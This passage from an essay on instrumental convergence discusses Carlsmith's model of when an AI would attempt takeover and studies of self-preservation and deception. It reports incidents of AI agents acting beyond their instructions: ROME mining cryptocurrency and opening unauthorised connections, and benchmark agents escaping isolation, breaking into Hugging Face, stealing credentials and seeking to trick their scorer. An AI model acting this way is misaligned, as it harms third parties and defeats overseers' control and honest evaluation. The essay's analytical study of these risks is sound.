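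But comparative advantage shows only that trading with the person is better than ignoring her. If the AI could take the land and energy she lives on and use them to run another copy of itself for three minutes in every hour, it would get 5 more designs, which is more than the 4 it saves by trading. The trade then protects her only if taking her resources is difficult or risky. Salib and Goldstein say that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even with these rights.

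### When would an AI try to take over?

So far the arithmetic has counted only what each side would get. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) also includes what an agent would mind doing. An AI has to meet some other conditions first, such as being able to make and follow plans, noticing that it could take over, and caring about results far enough in the future. If an AI does meet these conditions, Carlsmith thinks its decision depends on five things:

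- how likely it is to succeed
- how good its best alternative is
- how much it values what it would gain
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, which he calls its inhibitions
- how much it would dislike trying and failing

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates these with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to leave her normal life and live abroad under a new identity. Suppose she values her present life at 50, life on the run with the money at 80, and failure at −40, and her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of the theft by 15. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−40) − 15 = 5, which is less than 50, so she stays in her job. If her chance of success were 99%, the theft would be worth 63.8 and she would do it, unless she had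 stronger scruples or a better job.

The same factors affect the bargain over the stock of 100. The stronger side's best alternative to fighting is the share that the weaker side offers. Fighting destroys 20 units, which makes victory less valuable. Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to rule a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that needed help from other AIs would probably also have to share the winnings with them. Inhibitions against fighting widen the range of possible deals. If the side with a 95% chance of winning dislikes fighting enough to take 30 off its expected 76, it will accept anything above 46, and the weaker side could get as much as 54.

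Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies on an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI is unlikely to fail and can probably find a method that its inhibitions don't rule out, so even a slight benefit is enough to motivate it. This is how Bostrom can imagine a machine taking over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little Bostrom assumes the machine would give up by taking over. Someone who wanted both a paperclip and a week with her family wouldn't leave her family for a month of hacking and conquest just to check on the paperclip.

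If taking over is harder than that, a combination of fairly ordinary restraints might be enough. People prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and few people could be trusted if either were the only safeguard. Carlsmith thinks it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent could become able to take over easily, especially if AI improves very quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to avoid this. He considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's motives reliably enough.

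## Have AI systems sought resources that nobody asked them to get?

An AI system that gathers resources is an example of instrumental convergence if nobody asked for the resources, the system got them because they would help with some further goal, and systems with quite different goals do the same when they have the same opportunity. A program that buys shares because its user told it to doesn't qualify, because it is following an instruction. Most of the evidence so far shows only that nobody asked for the resources.

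A single experiment could test all of this. Researchers could assign copies of one AI agent to work on Ruth's organ, Tomasz's beetle or Ines's recordings, and give every copy access to the same unclaimed computing budget. In some runs, the budget would be useless for the project. If the copies took it in 60% of the runs where it could help, whichever project they had, but in only 5% of the others, that would be good evidence that they took it as a means to finish the project. If they took it in 60% of both kinds of run, it would look more like a habit left over from training.

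None of the studies and incidents below has this design, so other explanations remain possible. The system may be imitating text it was trained on, the prompt may have invited the behaviour, or training on a narrow task may have rewarded it directly.

### Keys that open nothing

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents play a game of opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they needed only half.

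Nobody asked the agents to collect spare keys, but the spare keys didn't serve a further goal either. Collecting keys had helped the agents open chests so reliably in training that they seem to have learned to pursue keys for their own sake. A good planner that wanted only to open chests would have stopped at five keys.

Agents can also collect information they don't need. Gopher, a language model, was given arithmetic expressions to evaluate and could request any missing numbers, but it output redundant questions even when nothing was missing. In another game, agents that were still bad at chopping down trees learned to chop as fast as they could. Once they became good at it, they destroyed the whole forest and went without reward for a long time before they found a sustainable rate. So an agent can take far more than it needs without any convergent pressure, and someone who saw only the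 pile of keys could easily mistake it for evidence of that pressure.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Acquiring money would be more telling than acquiring keys, since money helps with so many things. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs software, on servers in Alibaba's cloud. The firewall reported suspicious traffic from those servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept coinciding with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Its prompts contained no instruction to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

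The team doesn't report what the mining was for or how many episodes there were, though the violations recurred over several training runs. The team calls the violations "instrumental side effects" of using tools, but a side effect isn't a means to anything. If the agent had no use for the money, the mining is closer to the surplus keys than to Ruth's grant.

Imitation seems a plausible explanation. ROME's training material drew on about a million collections of code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, and presumably some of that code was for mining. An agent trying out commands could reproduce it without planning to use the proceeds. The team says the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, which leaves open whether mining was their purpose. Reward for a narrow task is a weaker explanation here, because it's hard to see how mining would help a program pass its tests.

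### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides much better evidence of purpose. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

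Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that, without being asked, the agents had acquired working account credentials, private records from Hugging Face, the use of another customer's rented cloud computer, and administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and said that other approaches would fail.

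The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The investigators had AI models read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and label every motive that each agent expressed:

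| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. So although two-thirds of the agents expressed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, these could have been the main motive for only about one in ten. One would expect this pattern if the agents sought infrastructure and credentials as means to other ends.

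Another sign that a goal is instrumental is that the agent drops it when it stops being useful, as Ruth would drop her application if someone repaired the organ for free. One agent that coordinated many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to break into. After its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR adds that the record of this agent ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

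Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's own technical report, which says that the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Training on narrow tasks could have made the agents fixate on passing the test, and they could then have stolen credentials because these seemed useful for passing. Training would be a competing explanation if collecting credentials had been rewarded so often that the agents now did it whether or not it helped, as the agents in the game did with keys. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

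The agents had been asked to hack something, which makes hacking something else less surprising. But they hadn't been asked to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they often recognised that their actions were unintended. One justified itself with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its mention of peers suggests another explanation. A quarter of the 100 agents cited an assignment from another agent, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that treated such an assignment as a legitimate instruction was, in its own view, getting something it had been asked to get.

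We also can't learn much from the incident about agents with different final goals, because all of these agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, even though they had many different programs to break into. The 700 agents also weren't independent cases, since they read one another's messages and about 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model. METR couldn't run that model, so it couldn't check what the same agents would have done with a solvable task or an unrelated one.

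The motive counts are also rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the labelling, and the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully.

How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000, the 1,200 that exchanged messages were 6% of it. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, so they had the opportunity to join and many other agents around them, and over 90% of them took part.

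### Asking the same questions throughout training

If the pressure towards instrumental goals grows as training makes a system better at pursuing objectives, later versions of a model should show more of it than earlier ones. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive versions of a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 written tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None of these categories is acquiring resources as such, though hacking and self-copying come close. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed reasoning towards instrumental goals.

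| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. This is the stage where the convergence argument would suggest an increase, and the rate did peak there before falling to less than half its starting level. If training had made no difference between the starting and final versions, a fall this large would occur at most about 3% of the time. A preliminary test of a larger version of the model found a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

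The peak is less certain than the fall. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final version's answers but on only 55% at step 200, where two judges guessing at random would agree on about half. Some tasks also describe the behaviour in openly harmful terms, and Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The wording can't easily explain the fall, because every version answered the same tasks. The limit on answer length might explain some of it, since reinforcement learning often makes a model reason at greater length, and the limit may have cut off more of the later versions' answers before they reached a plan.

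Even a reliable score would only show what a model writes about a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what it does in a real one. Conflicting instructions may also explain why models resist shutdown in tests, according to a criticism by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda cited in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A model instructed both to finish a job and to allow a shutdown may resist because it has misjudged which instruction takes priority. A test of resource-seeking would have the same flaw if its prompt included instructions both to succeed by any means and to stay within a budget.

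Giving an agent no task avoids conflicting instructions. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents that had a memory and a way to message their operator, but no assigned task. Each settled into one of three patterns: building projects, studying its own workings, or philosophising. None gathered resources, but they had no means of acquiring any. They also had no assigned goal that resources would serve, so the convergence argument makes no clear prediction about them.

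### Usefulness, tendency and degree

None of this evidence shows that resources are useful for almost any goal. At Hugging Face, the resources weren't useful for the goal the agents had. Within hours of finding one another, the agents could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they believed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had got its answer in an unintended way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The stolen credentials seemed useful only because of a false belief, like the petrol that the woman in the earlier example mistook for gin.

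The incident is better evidence of a tendency. It shows that a capable system with a narrow goal will sometimes acquire access and computing power that nobody asked it to get, because they seem likely to help. It can't show that systems with unrelated goals would do the same. Pierucci and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking, and suggest that existing systems were probably not sophisticated enough for it. That may be right, but if so, the absence of cases isn't evidence for or against the theory. The agents at Hugging Face were at least sophisticated enough to seek access deliberately and to say what it was for.

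There is less evidence about how far such systems would go. The agents broke into another company's servers to pass a test, which went well beyond their instructions. One agent refused to join the attack, another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found that such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

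## Does usefulness for a goal give an agent a reason, and how strong is it?

Ruth will probably apply for the £10,000 if she expects it to help get the organ playing again, but whether she has a reason to apply is a separate question. The natural answer is that if she has a reason to get the organ repaired, she also has a reason to do what would help. Philosophers call this passing of a reason from an end to its means "instrumental transmission".

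Exactly what gets transmitted is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some principles that cover only necessary means, without which the end can't happen, and others that cover sufficient means, which are enough to bring it about. The grant is neither, since Ruth had a 30% chance of success without applying and only an 80% chance once she had the money. Most all-purpose resources likewise improve the odds without being necessary or sufficient, so any reason to gather them needs a broader principle. Joseph Raz offers one, on which an undefeated reason to do something gives us reason to follow any one of the plans that would facilitate it.

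A broader principle also has to specify how much of the reason for an end carries over to the means. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can't do so unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. He seems to have less reason to accept than Professor Dispatch, who would almost certainly write it. Likewise, someone who would win Ruth's grant and leave it in the bank has less reason to apply than Ruth, even if both organs matter equally. Some philosophers resist this verdict on Procrastinate because, if he ought to accept and write the review and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do.

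Sometimes a reason to pursue a goal gives an agent no reason to take a particular means to it. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will stop her pain. A second drug would first neutralise the original one and then combine with it to form a third, which would also stop the pain. The second drug would help cause her relief, but the slightest trouble in giving it would be enough to decide against it, which suggests the doctor has no reason to give it. Extra money for Ruth's repair is superfluous in the same way if an organ builder is going to do the repair for free.

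Whether an agent has a reason to take a means also depends on the end it is meant to serve. Ruth could raise £10,000 towards getting the organ playing by selling its pipes, but the organ can't play without them. The encyclopedia has a similar case from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny needs to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display. He could bake a giant loaf, but that would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. A reason to get money for some purpose is therefore not a reason to get it in every possible way, or to get as much as possible.

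### A useful means to a bad end

Philosophers who disagree about the madman and his nuclear button will disagree in the same way about a man who wants petrol to burn down Ruth's church. If reasons depend on what is independently valuable, he presumably has no reason to burn the church, so his plan gives him no reason to buy petrol. He may still have a reason to buy it for his lawnmower, since all-purpose means often have some innocent use, but on this view the arson adds nothing to the case for buying it.

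The petrol's usefulness for arson is no reason at all to get it, so there is nothing for other reasons to outweigh. Transmission only carries reasons from an end to its means, so when there is no reason to pursue the end, being useful for it gives no reason to take the means.

People also disagree about cases where the end is good and the means is terrible. Suppose the only way to improve a college's policies is to kill an old don who vetoes every change. Some people deny that there is any reason at all to kill him. Raz and the philosopher Mark Schroeder suggest that there is a reason, but that mentioning it sounds wrong because it is too heavily outweighed to be worth mentioning. This may partly explain why it sounds wrong. But even if we make clear that we are counting the weakest reasons, it may still seem that there is nothing to be said for killing the don.

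Perhaps deciding on an end is enough to give a person a reason for the means. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) discusses the usual objection, which is that this lets people create reasons out of nothing, or "bootstrap" them. If the arsonist had no reason to buy petrol on Monday, deciding on Tuesday to burn the church shouldn't give him one.

But the reasons for an end don't seem to fully explain instrumental reasons when more than one choice is permissible. Suppose repairing the organ and recasting the church bells would be equally good, and Ruth settles on the organ. She now seems to have a reason to order leather instead of bell metal, though the reasons for the two projects are still evenly matched. The same paper proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to take the means for the sake of the end. If so, Ruth has a reason to raise money for the organ, and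 someone who raised the same sum but forgot about the organ wouldn't be doing what that reason supports.

### Coherence without a reason for the means

An arsonist intends to burn the church and believes he can't do it without buying petrol, but he doesn't intend to buy any. Something seems to have gone wrong with him. Many philosophers explain this by saying that his attitudes are incoherent, whether or not he has any reason to get petrol.

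*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out John Broome's version, which is a conditional. Rationality requires that if, at a certain time, a person intends an end, believes that it won't happen without a certain means, and believes that the means won't happen unless she intends it at that time, then she intends the means. Ruth can satisfy this requirement by intending to order leather or by giving up on the organ, and the arsonist can satisfy it by buying petrol or by leaving the church alone. The requirement rules out a combination of attitudes, so it doesn't by itself count in favour of the means.

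The requirement also seldom applies to gathering resources. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. Raz thinks opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. Ruth isn't incoherent if she ignores the grant and starts work with her savings, because she doesn't believe the grant is necessary. She would be more likely to violate the requirement by not ordering an irreplaceable part than by not building up a reserve of money.

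Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality was a myth, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats his objections as special cases of wider doubts that Niko Kolodny and Broome raised about coherence. Some answer such doubts by arguing that coherence is part of what it is to be an agent, but Leffler (2024) rejects this approach in *Rationality, Shmationality*.

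### If the goal goes, does the reason go too?

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that the case for instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality.

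In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday while she had the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal that she still has. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. He claims only that giving it up isn't instrumentally irrational, and he doesn't predict that agents will do so.

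A critic in the same discussion adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic thinks Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one otherwise. The paper's reply is that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need later, but not when that means is the goal itself, because you will never fail at a goal you still have. The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not you are there to experience the failure.

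The critic seems right if Marian still intends to finish the wall when she decides not to press the button, because her attitudes at that moment are incoherent under Broome's requirement. But the requirement doesn't apply if she gives up the wall at that moment, since she then has no use for the button. Coherence therefore allows an agent to drop a goal, but not to keep it today while knowingly letting it lapse tomorrow.

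*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the standard argument that an expected-utility maximizer judges any change to its utility function by the function it has now, and so refuses the change. If Ruth has a 50% chance of getting the organ to play and would have no chance if she lost interest, her present preferences count against losing interest. An agent could instead judge each future day by the goals it will have on that day, but another participant in the discussion notes that such an agent would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

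The timing problem therefore gives us little ground to expect maximizers to abandon their goals. It also doesn't contradict Gallow's finding that random desires favour their own preservation, because that finding concerns what an agent is likely to choose. The problem matters more for what reasons an agent has. If Ruth can stop caring about the organ without being irrational, and her reasons come from her desires, then her reason to gather resources for it may disappear when she stops caring. If her reasons come from the value of a working organ, she may still have that reason afterward.

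Even on the first view, leather and money differ. Once Ruth loses interest in the organ, leather is probably no use to her, but money will help with nearly anything she takes up next.

### Reasons that almost any desire would support

Schroeder uses this sort of overlap in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He argues that all reasons for action depend on desires, which makes moral reasons hard to explain, because people seem to have them whatever they want. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, describes Schroeder's answer as being that some acts could promote an agent's goals whatever those goals were. Each person's reason would still depend on her desires, but not on her having any particular desire.

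Some philosophers explain reasons for belief in the same way. Ruth needs accurate beliefs about the price of leather, Tomasz needs them about where the beetle was last seen, and believing what the evidence supports helps them both. This kind of reason is hard to lose. If Tomasz stopped caring about beetles, he would no longer have a reason to buy a beetle net, but nearly any other interest would give him the same reason to follow the evidence.

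Sharadin points out that philosophers have mostly used such arguments to reach welcome conclusions. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that beings with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have a reason to want a world where people help one another. Bostrom's argument has the same form, but he concludes that superintelligent agents would have reasons to do things that endanger everyone else.

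Nearly everyone could have the same reason even if it is a weak one. Suppose a thousand different desires would each give Ruth a reason to want £10. She doesn't have all of those desires, and £10 would barely help satisfy most of the ones she has. Because so many desires would support the reason, many agents would have it, and changing their goals wouldn't usually remove it. But this doesn't show how strong the reason is for any of them.

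### What does it take to promote a goal?

Sharadin thinks the convergence argument depends on an unexamined notion of promotion. He reconstructs the argument from two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of her goals, and trying to get extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any agent has a reason to try to get them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and disputes the second.

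The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. This account needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin considers three, using the example of Artie, who wants a job at Princeton.

Doing nothing can sometimes promote a goal, which is a problem for the view that an act promotes a goal only if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie will get the job he wants if he does nothing and be rejected if he does anything else. Doing nothing is then his only way to promote his goal, but the view doesn't count it as promoting the goal, because doing nothing can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.

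On another account, an act promotes a goal only if it makes the goal more likely than not doing the act would. Suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to the head of department or the dean, but lose it if he writes to the college president. If he doesn't write to the head of department, he will write to the dean. Writing to the head of department then makes no difference to his chances, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

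The remaining answer compares the probability just after the act with the probability just before it. Artie, now hired, wants tenure:

| Publishing habit | Chance Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| regular | 88% | 95% |
| sporadic | 10% | 75% |
| none | 2% | 0.1% |

Artie's overall chance of tenure beforehand is about 91%. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 75%, so sporadic publishing would count as working against tenure. Sharadin finds this absurd, because Artie surely has some reason to publish sporadically, even if he has more reason to publish regularly.

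Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to make promotion contrastive: an act promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If instrumental reasons depend on promotion, they are contrastive too. Ruth has a reason to apply for the grant rather than sit at home, but perhaps no reason to apply for it rather than start work.

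Sharadin agrees that nearly any goal favours extreme resources if the alternative is having none. But he argues that this is dangerous only when an agent has to choose between the two. He compares it with the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Brett's neighbours needn't worry unless he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin says that if every agent, human or artificial, had a guaranteed basic income, nobody would have to choose between extreme resources and none.

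A reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources would be more alarming, but Sharadin denies that most goals provide one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum can do it as well with $1 as with $1 million. A fortune would hinder someone who wants to belong to the middle class.

He then considers open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem better. He replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are like this. He adds that pursuing an extreme amount of resources is usually harder than pursuing a moderate amount, and can go wrong in more disastrous ways.

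### Matching the world to the goal

The main rival account of promotion, the fit-based account, doesn't rely on probability. On this account, an act promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal's content more closely. For example, each grain that a sand-counting machine counts brings the world closer to one where it has counted them all. The account can also handle goals that nobody can achieve. If a woman's goal is to achieve nothing, achieving it would itself be an achievement, so her chance of success is always zero. Yet she seems to get closer to it by failing at something else.

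Sharadin argues that the fit-based account doesn't support convergence either. Owning a great deal of energy doesn't bring the world closer to one where the machine has counted the sand, unless energy is part of its goal. Similarly, giving another dollar to someone who already has a million doesn't bring the world closer to one where he has a stick of gum.

This argument seems to prove too much, because the fit-based account, taken alone, also seems to deny Ruth a reason to apply for the grant, or even to catch a bus to the leather merchant. On the day she receives the grant, her church is no more like one with a playing organ than it was the day before. One could reply that the comparison should include everything she will later do with the money, but then the machine's energy could also bring the machine closer to its goal. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the fit-based account usually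 combine it with one about probability, and that a defender of Bostrom who did so would return to the contrastive argument.

The contrastive argument is stronger, but the gum example depends on the two probabilities being exactly equal. With $1, Sharadin might have a 99% chance of getting his gum. With $1 million, it might be 99.01%, because he could pay another customer for the last packet. Bostrom's machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could likewise keep gaining a little certainty by checking again. If any increase in probability is enough for a reason, many easily satisfied goals may give an agent some reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones.

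The reason may be negligible, however. Sharadin mostly sets aside the strength of reasons in this paper, but he thinks that dangerous convergent reasons, if there are any, are probably very weak. He also thinks it plausible that agents would have strong instrumental reasons to acquire moderate amounts of resources.

### How much weight reaches the means?

On a simple account, the weight of an instrumental reason is proportional both to how strongly the agent desires the end and to how much the means raises the end's probability. If Ruth wanted the organ twice as much, or if the grant would help twice as much, her reason to apply would have twice the weight.

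Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, keeps the increase in probability as a factor but replaces strength of desire with the weight of one's ultimate reason for the end. He leaves open whether ultimate reasons come from desires or from something else. If they depend on value, the arsonist's end can have zero weight however much he wants it, and it then gives him no reason to take even a means that would make success much more likely.

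Bedke measures the increase from the worst thing the agent could do for that end:

weight of the means = weight of the end × (chance of the end with this act − chance with the worst available act)

His main example is finishing a paper. Staying at home gives him a 75% chance of finishing it, going to the park 50%, and going to the cinema 25%. If finishing the paper has a weight of 100, he has a reason with a weight of 50 to stay at home and one with a weight of 25 to go to the park. The goal of finishing the paper gives him no reason to go to the cinema.

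Bedke considers comparing each act with the average of its alternatives instead. The alternatives to going to the park have a 75% and a 25% chance of success, which average 50%, so going to the park would not be a means. But if staying at home had a 74% chance instead of 75%, going to the park would become a means. Bedke thinks that whether something is a means shouldn't depend on how good one's best option is.

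Bedke also considers measuring every act from zero. The park would then get 50 and the cinema 25, even though the cinema is the worst option for the paper. But his own account has an awkward result too, because adding a terrible option can increase the weight of the reasons for all the others. He admits to being conflicted about this and ranks the account that starts from zero a close second.

An act can also accompany success without helping to produce it. Kolodny's example is a boxer who always twitches before he throws a punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he twitches, but twitching isn't a means to landing one. Bedke therefore requires that the act help make the end more likely. If people with expensive binoculars find more beetles only because they are keener, Tomasz has no reason to buy a pair.

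A means can matter even if it will probably never be used. In one of Bedke's cases, a nuclear missile is approaching, and an interceptor already in flight has a 50% chance of stopping it. Firing a second interceptor would raise the overall chance to 75%, while sending an electromagnetic pulse instead would raise it to 70%. The second interceptor would stop the missile only if the first one missed, so the chance that it would be what stops the missile is 25%. The pulse would act first, so its chance is 40%. Bedke still thinks there is more reason to fire the second interceptor, because it makes success more likely. By the same reasoning, Ruth can have a good reason to keep a reserve fund that she will probably never spend.

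### Two ends and some extra money

Suppose Ruth's ultimate reason to get the organ playing has a weight of 100. The organ now has a 0.5 chance of playing again, and with extra money the chance would be 0.6. Her reason to get the money, compared with carrying on as she is, then has a weight of 100 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 10.

Ruth also has a reason to start a children's choir, with a weight of 60. The same money would raise the choir's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 60 × 0.1 = 6, so the money is now worth 16 if there is enough for both projects. If she could spend it on only one of them, it would be worth 10, the larger of the two gains.

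On Bedke's account, 10 is the weight of her organ-based reason to get the money only if carrying on is the worst she could do for the organ. Suppose she could also leave the organ out in the rain:

| Act | Chance the organ plays | Weight measured from the worst act | Weight measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave it in the rain | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| carry on | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| get the extra money | 0.6 | 50 | 60 |

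The choice of baseline changes the weight assigned to each act but not the difference between acts. Getting the money weighs 10 more than carrying on in both columns, and that difference is what matters if Ruth is deciding between the two.

It would be a mistake to add 100 to the value of getting the money just because the money serves an end worth 100. Measured from zero, carrying on is worth 50 and getting the money is worth 60. Adding 100 would raise the value of getting the money to 160 and its advantage from 10 to 110. But the 60 already includes the organ's importance. The extra 100 would count the organ a second time, and at full value, even though the money makes only a tenth of the difference between certain failure and certain success.

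Bedke rules out this kind of double counting by not letting an end be a means to itself, and by calculating every weight directly from the ultimate ends. Otherwise the grant, the leather it buys and the bellows the leather mends could each have a weight of 100 for their usefulness to the organ, and Ruth would still have a strong reason to get the money even if the organ builder did the repair for free.

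Goals that Ruth might have had but doesn't have add nothing either. The money would have helped her look for the beetle if she had cared about it, but on the view that reasons come from desires, that gives her no reason now. Goals she may adopt later are a harder case. If there is a 25% chance that next year she will take up a project worth 80, and the money would improve its chances by 0.1, one could add 0.25 × 80 × 0.1 = 2. This assumes a possible future goal can give her a reason today, which someone who ties reasons to present desires would deny.

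### When the numbers don't settle the weight

Bedke notes that Schroeder rejects the idea that a reason's weight is proportional to how much the act promotes a desire. On Schroeder's account, one reason is weightier than another if there is more reason to give it weight in deliberation. Those further reasons may also conflict, and then their weight depends on still further reasons. The process can stop when there is a reason on one side and none on the other.

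Suppose Ruth wants the organ mainly to outdo the next village, and her desire has a strength of 100. The proportional account still gives a weight of 10 to money that would raise her chance of getting it by 0.1. On Schroeder's account, there may be good reasons to take her rivalry less seriously, and then the money has less weight than the proportional account gives it. He counts only reasons that anyone engaged in weighing would share, so paying Ruth to treat the organ as more important wouldn't make it more important.

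This lets Schroeder base reasons on desires without claiming that the most intense desires always produce the weightiest reasons. But it means that we can't calculate the weight of a reason to acquire resources from the desire and the probabilities alone. Someone who claims that the reason is strong has to explain why it is right to give it that much weight, and the fact that nearly everyone has the reason doesn't explain this.

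### A chance that is already 0.99

If the organ already has a 0.99 chance of playing, no amount of money can raise that chance by more than 0.01. Compared with carrying on, more money is therefore worth at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the organ. If the choir's chance is also 0.99, the money is worth at most another 0.6 for the choir. And if Ruth's month on the application lowered the organ's chance to 0.97, that drop would count against applying by 2.

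This limit applies only to ends that either happen or don't. Each of Ines's recordings may be worth something, so more money can keep helping her until she runs out of dialect speakers. A machine calculating the digits of pi would never run out of digits. The strength of its reason to keep acquiring resources would depend on how much each further digit was worth. If digits were worth nothing, it would have no reason to acquire resources, however useful they were for the calculation.

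The limit also depends on how much the end matters. An end with a weight of 100,000 can still give a reason with a weight of 1,000 when its chance of success is already 0.99. So a small increase in probability gives a light reason only if the end isn't enormously important.

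## Can being an agent be enough to give someone reasons?

If Ruth's reasons to raise money come from her desires, she can lose them by no longer caring about the organ. If they come from the value of a working organ, someone has to explain what makes it valuable and why that should matter to a person who doesn't care about organs. Constitutivists try to avoid both problems by holding that some reasons or norms bind every agent because of what it is to be an agent.

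Most of their arguments go roughly like this:

1. Action has a feature that it can't lack, such as a certain aim. Anything without that feature isn't an action.
2. The feature sets a standard of success, so some actions are better than others as actions.
3. The standard applies to every agent, whatever else the agent wants.
4. Every agent therefore has a reason to meet the standard.

If the feature is an aim, philosophers call it a constitutive aim. David Enoch is probably constitutivism's best-known critic, but even he finds it natural and attractive. He explains in *Constitutivism* that it promises to account for reasons using only an understanding of action, without raising special puzzles about what reasons are or how we know about them.

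### Chess and its limits

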